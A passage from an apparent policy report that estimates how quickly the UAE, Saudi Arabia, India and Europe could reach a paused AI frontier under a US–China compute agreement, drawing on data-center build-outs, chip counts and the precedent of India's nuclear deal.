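Chinese officials would have good reason to see the site as an American reserve outside the limits. Its two million H100-equivalents are about as many as all of China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. At the same ratio of chips to power, the full 5-gigawatt campus would have about ten million, or a third of the current American total. If a treaty capped chips on American soil only, American companies could meet the cap and expand in Abu Dhabi. Soviet negotiators similarly complained that the American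 total left out British and French missiles. Washington could answer that the UAE is a sovereign country with its own plans, but that would hardly reassure Beijing, because it would mean that neither party to the treaty controls the chips.

Iran's armed forces have treated Gulf data centers as part of the American side. In the spring of 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, they named Stargate UAE as a possible target.

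### Iran's attacks and the move to dispersed sites

The war began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, the Iranian military released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

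The UAE is now revising its plans for the campus, six people familiar with them told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt would go ahead at the original site with added protection. The other four would probably go to a network of sites around the country, some underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

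Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or dates, but they are unlikely to speed up the project. Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt will be ready in January 2028, assuming that eight more 100-megawatt buildings go up at staggered times and each takes about a year and a half. That estimate does not include time for air defenses or heavier walls. Dispersed sites would each need their own land, power connection and guards, and tunneling is slow. However, a delay to one power connection would not hold up the whole network, and the builders could open each site as they finish it.

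Outsiders would find such a network of a dozen smaller sites, some of them inside mountains, harder to find and count than a ten-square-mile campus in flat desert. The database in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* relies on satellite pictures, permits and other public records. The sites could not be hidden completely, because 100 megawatts of chips give off 100 megawatts of heat, which has to leave the mountain, and the power has to get in. But an analyst would first have to know where to look. The war has already reduced what the public can see. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, a page in a commercial directory, now restricts the addresses and coordinates of sites in some Middle Eastern countries to subscribers.

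Dispersal lengthens the time needed to detect a violation of a US–China agreement and makes a military response less effective. A party that discovered a forbidden program in a third state could attack the data centers as a last resort, and the March strikes showed that an attack can disrupt a cloud service for months. Bunkers and interceptors built to defend against Iran would also protect against other attackers. Because the threat from Iran gives the UAE an obvious reason to build these defenses, neither party could treat their construction as evidence that the UAE intended to hide a training run.

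### Electricity and money

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If full capacity is 5 gigawatts, this implies that the country now uses about 20 gigawatts on average. The first 200 megawatts would then need about 1 percent of current demand and the one-gigawatt cluster about 5 percent, or 6 to 7.5 percent with cooling and other overhead. IT Business Net's headline claims that the one-gigawatt campus needs more power than the country forecast, but given these percentages it cannot refer to total demand. The UAE can probably power Stargate UAE without much trouble, but five gigawatts would require new power stations and lines. The campus would also need the most cooling in summer, when air-conditioning already strains the grid.

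Saudi Arabia uses well over twice as much electricity as the UAE, so its more immediate problem is how fast it can build data centers. It added about 400 megawatts of capacity of all kinds in roughly the four years to early 2026. Humain alone proposes 1,900 megawatts by 2030 and then more than 4,000 in the following four years.

Saudi Arabia also has less money available for data centers than the size of its sovereign fund suggests. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, chips included, 1.9 gigawatts would cost $72 billion and 6 gigawatts would cost $228 billion, about a quarter of the Public Investment Fund's $900 billion. The fund has told its companies to rely on it less. Humain is preparing to sell shares by 2029 and, Hancock reports, wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers, which would pay for about 66 megawatts. The $667 million from the deals in Arab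 News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) would pay for about 18 more. Both sums could pay for considerably more capacity if combined with loans.

Humain can build faster if its customers bring their own chips. Its 100-megawatt site in Riyadh would cost an estimated $1 billion or so to build without chips, and almost $4 billion with them. If Amazon or xAI supplies the chips, Humain saves most of that money but gives up much of its control over what they run. Relying on customers' chips is therefore the cheapest way for Saudi Arabia to host a large amount of AI computing power, although it does little to help the country build its own AI program.

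### A worked example

The catch-up formula from the previous section needs the third state's compute as a share of the leader's. For the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, Epoch AI's figure is 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.84 percent of the American total of 30 million. By the square-root rule, the cluster could support research at 0.092 of the leader's pace. With a lag of 12 months, the catch-up time is

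(1/*g*) ln(1 + 0.5/0.092) ≈ 32 months.

The full gigawatt has eight times as many H100-equivalents as the first 200 megawatts with five times the power, because Epoch AI expects newer chips in the later buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives a nearly identical ratio of H100-equivalents to power for a planned site in Texas, with 4.2 million for 2 gigawatts. The table also applies the Abu Dhabi ratio to Humain's 1.9 gigawatts. It includes the 35,000 chips that G42 and Humain were each allowed to buy in 2025, counting every chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the ratio implied by 100,000 chips in the first 200 megawatts.

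| Chips in one program | H100-equivalents | Share of US total, late 2026 | Catch-up time if compute doubles every 6 months | Catch-up time with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed running at Stargate UAE | 0 | 0% | None | None |
| One 35,000-chip license | 89,000 | 0.3% | 40 months | 159 months |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 0.8% | 32 months | 94 months |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 2.02 million | 6.7% | 19 months | 33 months |
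| Humain, 1.9 GW | 3.8 million | 13% | 15 months | 24 months |

The growth in the doubling-compute column is too fast for the Gulf. To catch up in 32 months, the program that began with 200 megawatts would need about 10.5 million H100-equivalents by August 2029, slightly more than the whole 5-gigawatt campus could supply even if all of it worked on one project. The program that began with 1 gigawatt would need more than 8 gigawatts.

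A more realistic calculation uses Epoch AI's construction dates. Suppose the parties pause in December 2026, the first 200 megawatts start that month, the cluster reaches a gigawatt in January 2028, and no more chips arrive. The leader's research in the 12 months before the pause would take 8.7 months at its final pace. By January 2028, the first 200 megawatts would repeat about 1.2 months of that work. The full cluster, at 0.26 times the leader's final pace, would need another 29 months for the rest. The total is about **42 months**, so the UAE would reach the paused frontier in mid-2030. If hardening the site delayed the last 800 megawatts by a year, the total would be about 50 months.

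Both results fall within a five-year pause, but they assume that OpenAI gives up the entire cluster and that an Emirati program takes it over on the first day. If the program had only G42's 35,000 licensed chips and could get no more, it would need more than 13 years.

### Staff, models and the right to use the chips

The formula assumes a research team as good as the leader's, and neither country has one of that size. Teams in both have trained large models, including Abu Dhabi's Falcon series and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, but none of these is at the frontier. Humain's planned $10 billion investment fund will back only companies that promise to use Saudi data centers or set up a workforce there, which suggests its managers see a need for both customers and skilled people. The war makes recruitment harder. Daniel Benaim, a former US official for the region, told Reuters that the conflict had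 been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states, which had long presented themselves as safe havens.

A 12-month lag is also an assumption. A program that started from a good open-weight model, about seven months behind the leaders, would reach the frontier in about 31 months on the construction schedule above, instead of 42. A government that took both the chips and usable weights from an American company's site in its country would have no lag to make up. OpenAI has to keep copies of its models' weights in Abu Dhabi to serve customers from there, and the xAI site in Saudi Arabia is meant for training future Grok models as well as running them. Encryption might keep the weights out of the government's reach, and it would lose its supply of American chips at once and quite possibly American military protection. The formula cannot represent this case because it treats the third state's models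 and the leader's as separate.

The right to use the chips matters most in the calculation and is the hardest part to quantify. In ordinary times, OpenAI's contract, the export rules and the Emirati government's interest in getting more chips all favor leaving the cluster to OpenAI. A pause would change the government's interest. If an agreement stopped OpenAI from training new models, it might need fewer chips in Abu Dhabi, and G42 would have a reason to find other work for them. If the agreement also stopped new chip exports to the Gulf, Washington would have given up its main leverage, the threat to withhold those chips.

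## India

India's government can allocate time on about 38,000 AI chips, which together have roughly 15 percent of the computing power planned for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Indian and American companies plan to build far more computing capacity in the country. India has also long stayed outside a treaty that stronger powers drafted, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It refused to join in 1968, built a bomb, and in 2008 gained access to most of the nuclear trade that the treaty's supporters had denied it.

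### The shared chips

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) to spend over five years. It owns few chips. Indian companies bid to supply them, and the government subsidizes users' bills. An H100 costs up to $40,000 in India, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), so buying 38,000 outright could cost $1.5 billion, more than the mission's whole budget.

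In the first round of bidding, ten companies offered 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A second round brought the total to 34,381. A third added 3,850, including 1,050 of Google's AI chips, as ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* reports. This brought the total to 38,231, the number a minister gave parliament in March 2026. NeGD (2025), a government digital services agency, lists bids offering chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, so American companies designed every type in the pool.

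These totals count chips that companies have agreed to supply, and installation can take much longer. By June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips then approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

Startups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies may apply for time at about ₹65 (70 cents) per chip-hour. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours, which the full pool could supply in ten days. The chip-hour total probably excludes the teams training large models, because the largest team alone appears to have received more.

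Officials disagree about whether India has too few AI chips or too little demand for them. The government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 blamed a global chip shortage for slowing AI in India, but in October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of the chips India had. Both may be right, because many of the chips do not suit the users who need the most computing power. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a research manager who says a large part of the pool of chips is better for running models than for training frontier ones. A consultant in the same article complains that leases are limited to seven days, which makes longer training runs risky.

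The government is now adding 10,000 chips on new terms. It will buy five years of computing time on them in advance and hand it out as applications arrive. At ₹115 an hour, the average winning price in earlier rounds, this would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half of the mission's budget. It would also give the government more control over these chips than it has over the rest of the pool.

Officials also plan to encourage the suppliers to sell spare computing time to customers anywhere in the world. India could then end up renting computing power to American and Chinese developers, though mainly to American ones, because Washington now restricts large-scale renting to Chinese companies.

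### The models and their lag

The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models: 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists the results so far, including a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by the university IIT Bombay. The best known are two models from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam trained them on 4,096 H100s for roughly $30 million, about a tenth of what a frontier model costs, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). It rented the chips from Yotta, an Indian data center company, and the government paid 40 percent of the bill.

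Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that these models beat the leading American ones on some tests of Indian languages and documents, but ORF Middle East describes India's AI capacity as short of the frontier. In February 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the larger model beat DeepSeek's R1, then a year old, on most benchmarks. R1 was slightly behind OpenAI's best model when it came out, so Sarvam's model was roughly 14 months behind the frontier when it launched. If India has released nothing better since, the lag had grown to about **24 months** by December 2026. This estimate relies on Sarvam's account of its own model, and the true lag may be longer.

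The lag also reflects how little India has spent. A better-funded Indian program could begin about seven months behind by building on a foreign open-weight model.

### Private sites

The largest projects in India are private, and most of their capacity has not been built yet. Europe 2031 counts three gigawatt-scale announcements, whose sizes match plans by the Indian conglomerate Reliance (3 gigawatts), Google (1 gigawatt), and OpenAI with the Tata Group (1 gigawatt). The table adds two smaller projects from the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026).

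| Project | Announced | Confirmed running | Who would decide what it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 3 GW | Nothing; first 120 MW due in the second half of 2026 | Reliance, subject to contracts with cloud customers |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | Nothing | Google |
| OpenAI and Tata | 100 MW, possibly rising to 1 GW | Nothing | OpenAI as customer, Tata as operator |
| Yotta | 20,736 Nvidia B300 chips near Delhi, due August 2026 | 8,192 H100s (November 2025) | Yotta, subject to contracts |
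| NxtGen | Over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Nothing | NxtGen, subject to contracts |

Yotta's planned cluster alone would have about 52,000 H100-equivalents, more than the public pool. The American plans are larger, but judging by their budgets, the chips will probably come slowly. Google has promised $15 billion over five years, which would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts of data centers, including chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion for AI and cloud computing in India, enough for less than half a gigawatt even if all of it went to AI data centers.

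Google's Indian partners, Adani and Airtel, are to supply buildings, power and cables. Google would run the chips, so an American company would have operating control. The Indian government has authority over the land and the electricity, which would let it shut the site down but not operate Google's systems. Reliance's site would matter more for an Indian program, because an Indian company would own and run it.

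### Catch-up times

The total number of AI chips in India has to be estimated from separate figures. The public pool, Yotta's new cluster, NxtGen's order and a small cluster at E2E Networks add up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may not be running. The American cloud companies do not publish how many chips they have in India. Doubling the total to allow for them gives a guess of about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

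The table uses the same catch-up formula, American total, and power conversion as before. Every chip in the public pool counts as one H100, and catch-up times are in months.

| Chips in one program | H100-equivalents | Share of US total | 12-month lag | 24-month lag | 24-month lag, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pool | 38,000 | 0.13% | 47 | 54 | 364 |
| All chips in India now (guess) | 200,000 | 0.7% | 34 | 40 | 159 |
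| Reliance's 3 GW, if complete | 3.6 million | 12% | 15 | 20 | 37 |
| All 5 GW announced, if complete | 6 million | 20% | 13 | 17 | 29 |

The last two rows overstate India's position because they compare its future sites with today's American total. The columns with growth also assume that India's compute doubles every six months. To catch up in 54 months, the public pool would have to grow to about 18 million H100-equivalents. It is growing much more slowly, and will go from about 34,000 chips in mid-2025 to 48,000 at the end of the current round. World capacity doubled about every seven months over the same period, so the pool's share of it has been shrinking.

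One Indian program could not easily use all 38,000 chips, because they belong to 14 companies with data centers in six cities, and a training run works best on chips in one place. The largest cluster confirmed to be running is Yotta's, with 8,192 H100s. Money for data is also short, because compute takes over 40 percent of the AI mission's budget. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government should spend more on Indian-language data, since chips get cheaper without its help.

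India's present chips therefore pose little danger to an agreement. Reliance's site could pose a serious danger if the company finishes it and the government takes it over for a national program.

### Refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India took part in the talks that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the mid-1960s it joined other nonaligned countries in asking for a balance of obligations, under which states without nuclear weapons would give up the option of building them while the nuclear powers reduced their own. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts they had worked out together. The final treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognized only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection, while the five promised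 only to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

India called this discriminatory and refused to sign. It also had a security reason. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. Indian diplomats had asked the great powers for protection against nuclear attack but received no guarantee they considered adequate.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. The governments that sold nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common export rules. From 1992 the group required buyers to put all their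 nuclear facilities under international inspection. India refused and lost access to most of the world's reactors and uranium.

These measures slowed India's nuclear power program without ending its weapons program. India tested five more devices in 1998. Ten years later, its power reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of fuel.

### The bargain of 2008

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 to bring India back into nuclear trade. The plan needed a change in American law, an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the consent of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group granted India a waiver on September 6, 2008, after several small countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had held out for stricter conditions.

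India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent inspection by 2014. It promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, to tighten its export controls, and not to pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. In return, it could buy reactors and uranium abroad, and the United States agreed to help it build a fuel reserve in case suppliers cut it off again. India kept its nuclear weapons and left the other eight reactors outside inspection.

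The suppliers gained a customer and insight into most of India's civilian program. The United States also gained a closer partner in Asia, which was probably its main reason for proposing the deal. India never joined the treaty and did not become a nuclear-weapon state under it. It applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 but did not become a member. China has objected, arguing that members must first sign the treaty.

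Critics of the deal argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that India was getting benefits meant for countries that had signed the treaty it refused. The first objection is hard to test because India does not publish its military production. The second is a real problem, and it would be worse for an AI agreement meant to attract many members. If India could get full access to chips while keeping an uninspected program, Saudi Arabia would have little reason to accept worse terms.

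However, the waiver gave inspectors access to reactors they could not otherwise have entered, and India has not tested a nuclear weapon since. An agreement that required full membership might not have achieved either result.

### From reactors to chips

India depends on foreign suppliers for AI chips even more than it did for nuclear reactors. It had some uranium of its own, though not enough, and learned to build reactors from Canadian designs, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In July 2026 India's cabinet approved ₹1.27 trillion (roughly $14 billion) for a second phase of its chip industry program, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). However, the most advanced factory under construction in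 the country is designed for much older kinds of chips.

Chips also wear out and become outdated faster than reactors. The Canadian-supplied reactor ran for 50 years, so India kept the use of it even after later sales were cut off. Sahdev estimates that an AI chip is useful for a few years and close to scrap after about eight. During a pause, though, old chips would keep more of their value, because the frontier an outsider was trying to reach would not advance.

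The catch-up formula implies that if India begins 24 months behind, receives no new chips, and its existing ones last eight years, it would need to start with at least 1.8 percent of the leader's compute, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents, to reach the paused frontier in that time. India's public pool has a fourteenth of that, but half a gigawatt at Jamnagar would be enough. Denying chips to states outside an agreement would therefore keep India from catching up if the cutoff began today, but might fail if it began in a few years. The parties would have to concede least to India if they made any offer before then.

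Some terms of the 2008 bargain would be hard to copy for AI. Inspectors can measure the fuel that enters and leaves a reactor, and a civilian reactor cannot be secretly converted into a weapons plant overnight. But a data center can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model in an afternoon, so inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing. Exempting eight sites out of 22 would also leave India with a large share of its breakout capacity. That exemption was tolerable in 2008 because India already had nuclear weapons, but India does not have frontier AI, so an exemption now would let it build a capability it lacks.

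India could keep a reserve of uranium for its power reactors for decades, but a reserve of AI chips would lose value every year. It would also give India the computing power that the agreement was meant to limit. The United States and China would have to guarantee something else, such as yearly chip deliveries to inspected sites or lasting access to their best models.

India could also lose the chance to bargain with competing suppliers. The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) points out that American sales policy toward China will affect whether India has one source of advanced computing power or several. Chinese chips might become a second source if China's chip industry grew, but under a US–China agreement, China would have the same reason to refuse sales to India as to Saudi Arabia.

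China's role is probably the greatest political obstacle. China would be one of the agreement's two founders, with a say over how many chips India could have, whereas in 2008 it was one reluctant member of the 45-country Nuclear Suppliers Group that exempted India from its export rules. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the border as recently as 2020, and it is difficult to imagine an Indian government accepting a limit set partly by China without something large in return.

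The choice of baseline would matter as much. A cap at existing levels would resemble the 1967 cutoff, because it would reward the countries that built first. It would leave the United States with 30 million H100-equivalents and India with perhaps 200,000. Indian officials who expected such a cap would have a reason to build quickly before it took effect. Gan finds a related problem in his two-country model. Cooperation fails at month 10.8 instead of 18.9 when the follower expects 45 percent of the control over what comes after a race, rather than half. This is because the country with less to gain from cooperating is more tempted to cheat.

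### What Indian officials want

Indian leaders have supported limits on how people use AI and asked for more computing power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in poorer countries that lack computing power, talent, data and money. At the G20 summit that November, he proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety built into the design, and strict bans on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. None of those bans would limit chips or model capabilities. India's AI governance guidelines, also from November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" among their principles.

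The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has played down the need for frontier models. At Davos in January 2026 he said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do 95 percent of the work. A government that believed this could accept a limit on frontier models without losing much, provided it could still buy chips to run smaller ones. But in July he also promised industry leaders that India would expand its computing capacity, which he called "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

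The Indian government has acknowledged on its Digital India website that AI chips come mainly from one country. It has tried to secure India's supply by working with the United States. In February 2026, the two countries promised in a joint statement to increase trade in AI chips, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip supply chains.

India has played a smaller part in writing AI treaties. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention, but none was from South Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

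India also nearly faced a chip limit set by another country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put India in a middle tier of countries, with a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 and more for approved companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before its main limits took effect. India's public pool alone, including chips from the current round of bidding, would nearly fill that allowance.

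## Europe

The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute. If the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents, the EU has at most 2 million, perhaps ten times as much as India. Europe differs from the Gulf states and India in that the French company Mistral trains large models of its own and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

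### AI Factories and gigafactories

The EU has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment according to slides from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. An AI Factory gives researchers and small companies time on a supercomputer and staff to help them use it. The most powerful of these computers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which provide less than 0.1 percent as much compute as the US has.

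The planned "AI gigafactories" would be much larger. A regulation from early 2026 allows public money for them, and in July EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The table combines funding terms from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) with chip numbers from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rules set each site's size as a multiple of Europe's best AI Factory, which the first-phase numbers assume has about 25,000 chips.

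| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips per site, first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Chips per site, second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million more | €800 million more |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

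Seven finished sites would have at least 600,000 chips, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents if the chips match Nvidia's GB300. The budget may be too small to buy that many. The EU and its member states would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, this €30 billion would buy about 0.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share, and the rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

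The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Bids were due on November 12, but in October the deadline moved to December 3 because no offers had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November EuroHPC extended the Lot 1 deadline to February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and it required anyone who had already filed a bid in either lot to file again, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to begin operating, so the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028.

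Several groups have announced bids. Nokia, Telia and three partners want to split one gigafactory among Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). The French supercomputer maker Bull has a Czech partner, Portugal is backing a site at Sines, and a French consortium called AION wants a gigawatt of capacity. In Germany, Vodafone and Ionos have left the construction company Hochtief's consortium, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026). Deutsche Telekom's chief executive has set conditions for bidding because he thinks the terms promise too little use of the chips, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*.

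His concern is reasonable, because the EU and its member states would buy only part of the computing time. The EU's purchases are capped at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them, so together they would typically pay for about a third. Each consortium has to find other customers, which may include American cloud companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that these customers may keep control over how their share is operated, exempt from some of the program's sovereignty conditions. An American company could therefore decide what most of the chips run in a European-owned gigafactory in Europe.

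### Private campuses

Private companies are planning larger sites than most of the gigafactories, though they have little running so far.

| Project | Running | Planned | Who would decide what it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, near Paris | Nothing as of June 2026 | €50 billion campus | Not yet clear |
| Mistral | Not confirmed | 13,800 Nvidia chips (March 2026 loan), and more sites | Mistral, with Microsoft using part |
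| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | About 10 MW | 20 MW | Telekom, subject to contracts |
| Schwarz Group, northeastern Germany | Nothing | 240 MW by 2033, later up to 1 GW | Schwarz, subject to contracts |
| Google, Finland | Existing data centers | At least €13 billion of investment in 2027 and 2028 | Google |

Fouju is the most important French site with Gulf money. The Emirati fund MGX is financing it with France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. At Epoch AI's price, €50 billion would buy about 1.5 gigawatts, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole EU has now. If negotiators counted chips by owner, they would have to assign part of the site to the United Arab Emirates, even though an investor's stake does not by itself bring operating control and the French government could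 regulate the site whoever owned it.

There is demand for European-run computing, but on a smaller scale. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that the first phase of Telekom's Munich site opened in February and is fully booked, with Siemens and Daimler Truck among the customers. Google's budget for Finland would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts if all of it went to AI data centers.

Data centers also take longer to build in Europe than in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a large one takes 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. France has shortened the process by preparing sites in advance.

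### Britain and Norway

Because Britain and Norway are outside the EU, they could not host a gigafactory, and an EU promise to join a US–China limit would not bind them. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a data centre in Britain typically takes 34 months, mainly because of the wait for a grid connection, which can exceed five years outside Scotland. Norway has abundant hydropower. In July 2025 the British company Nscale and Norway's Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as the first customer. Under that plan, a foreign company would have decided how most of Norway's AI chips were used.

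### Mistral

Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are an estimated six to eight months behind the frontier. Large 4 is probably somewhat further behind, so the calculations below assume a lag of 12 months, which is a rough estimate.

Mistral has trained on far less compute than the leaders. California's AI law treats a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and Schwab and colleagues found that no Mistral model had reached that threshold by July 30, 2026, three months before Large 4. A lack of chips may not keep the company below it much longer. In March, Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and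 runs at a third of its peak speed, together they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50 days with faster 8-bit arithmetic.

In September Mistral raised another €3 billion. Microsoft has agreed to use part of the computing capacity Mistral is building in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). As with OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, a pause could leave Microsoft needing fewer of the chips. Mistral already has the engineers to use the spare ones for training.

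Mistral could weaken a US–China pause even if it never reached the frontier. If the agreement stopped American and Chinese companies from releasing better open-weight models, Mistral could keep publishing its own. Once Mistral's models surpassed the best open-weight models already available, a program in India or Saudi Arabia could build on its latest release and have less catching up to do. Persuading France to restrict such releases might delay other countries outside the agreement more than it delayed France.

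### ASML

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, and only ASML sells machines that can print with it. TSMC depends on these machines to make AI chips. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines and has never let ASML sell one to China.

To jointly control the world's supply of AI chips, the United States and China would need to know where ASML's chipmaking machines are and prevent sales to factories outside their control. The United States could block many sales by itself because the machines contain American parts, including a light source that ASML makes in San Diego. But it would need Dutch cooperation to see ASML's records, direct its service engineers, or stop it from replacing the American parts in its designs. China has no comparable hold over ASML and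 would presumably want a Dutch commitment rather than an American promise to restrain the company.

The Dutch government could ask for something in return, as India did in 2008. But its leverage would work slowly, because factories would keep printing chips on their existing machines for as long as they could get parts and service, and a new machine takes many months to install and bring into full production. ASML also does little to help Europe build up its own compute, because Europe has no factory that makes leading AI chips in quantity.

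### Pooling the chips of several countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that "bridge powers" such as France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India could reach the frontier of AI together. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

They argue that the cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, so a small country pays little. But developing a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that each train their own frontier model together pay that cost ten times. A joint program would let them share the cost of developing one.

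The paper rejects three alternatives. A country that buys access to American or Chinese models can be cut off. Open-weight models lag closed models by more than six months, although some nearly match them in certain abilities after three months, and security agencies may stop the release of better ones. A national champion such as Mistral stays behind the frontier and needs equipment that a neighbor also has to buy.

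The partnership would have a few core research sites, fewer than one per member, and could link data centers in different countries for some of the training. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to the models. The paper also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who left those countries for American companies, so it shows how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit rather than how many it has.

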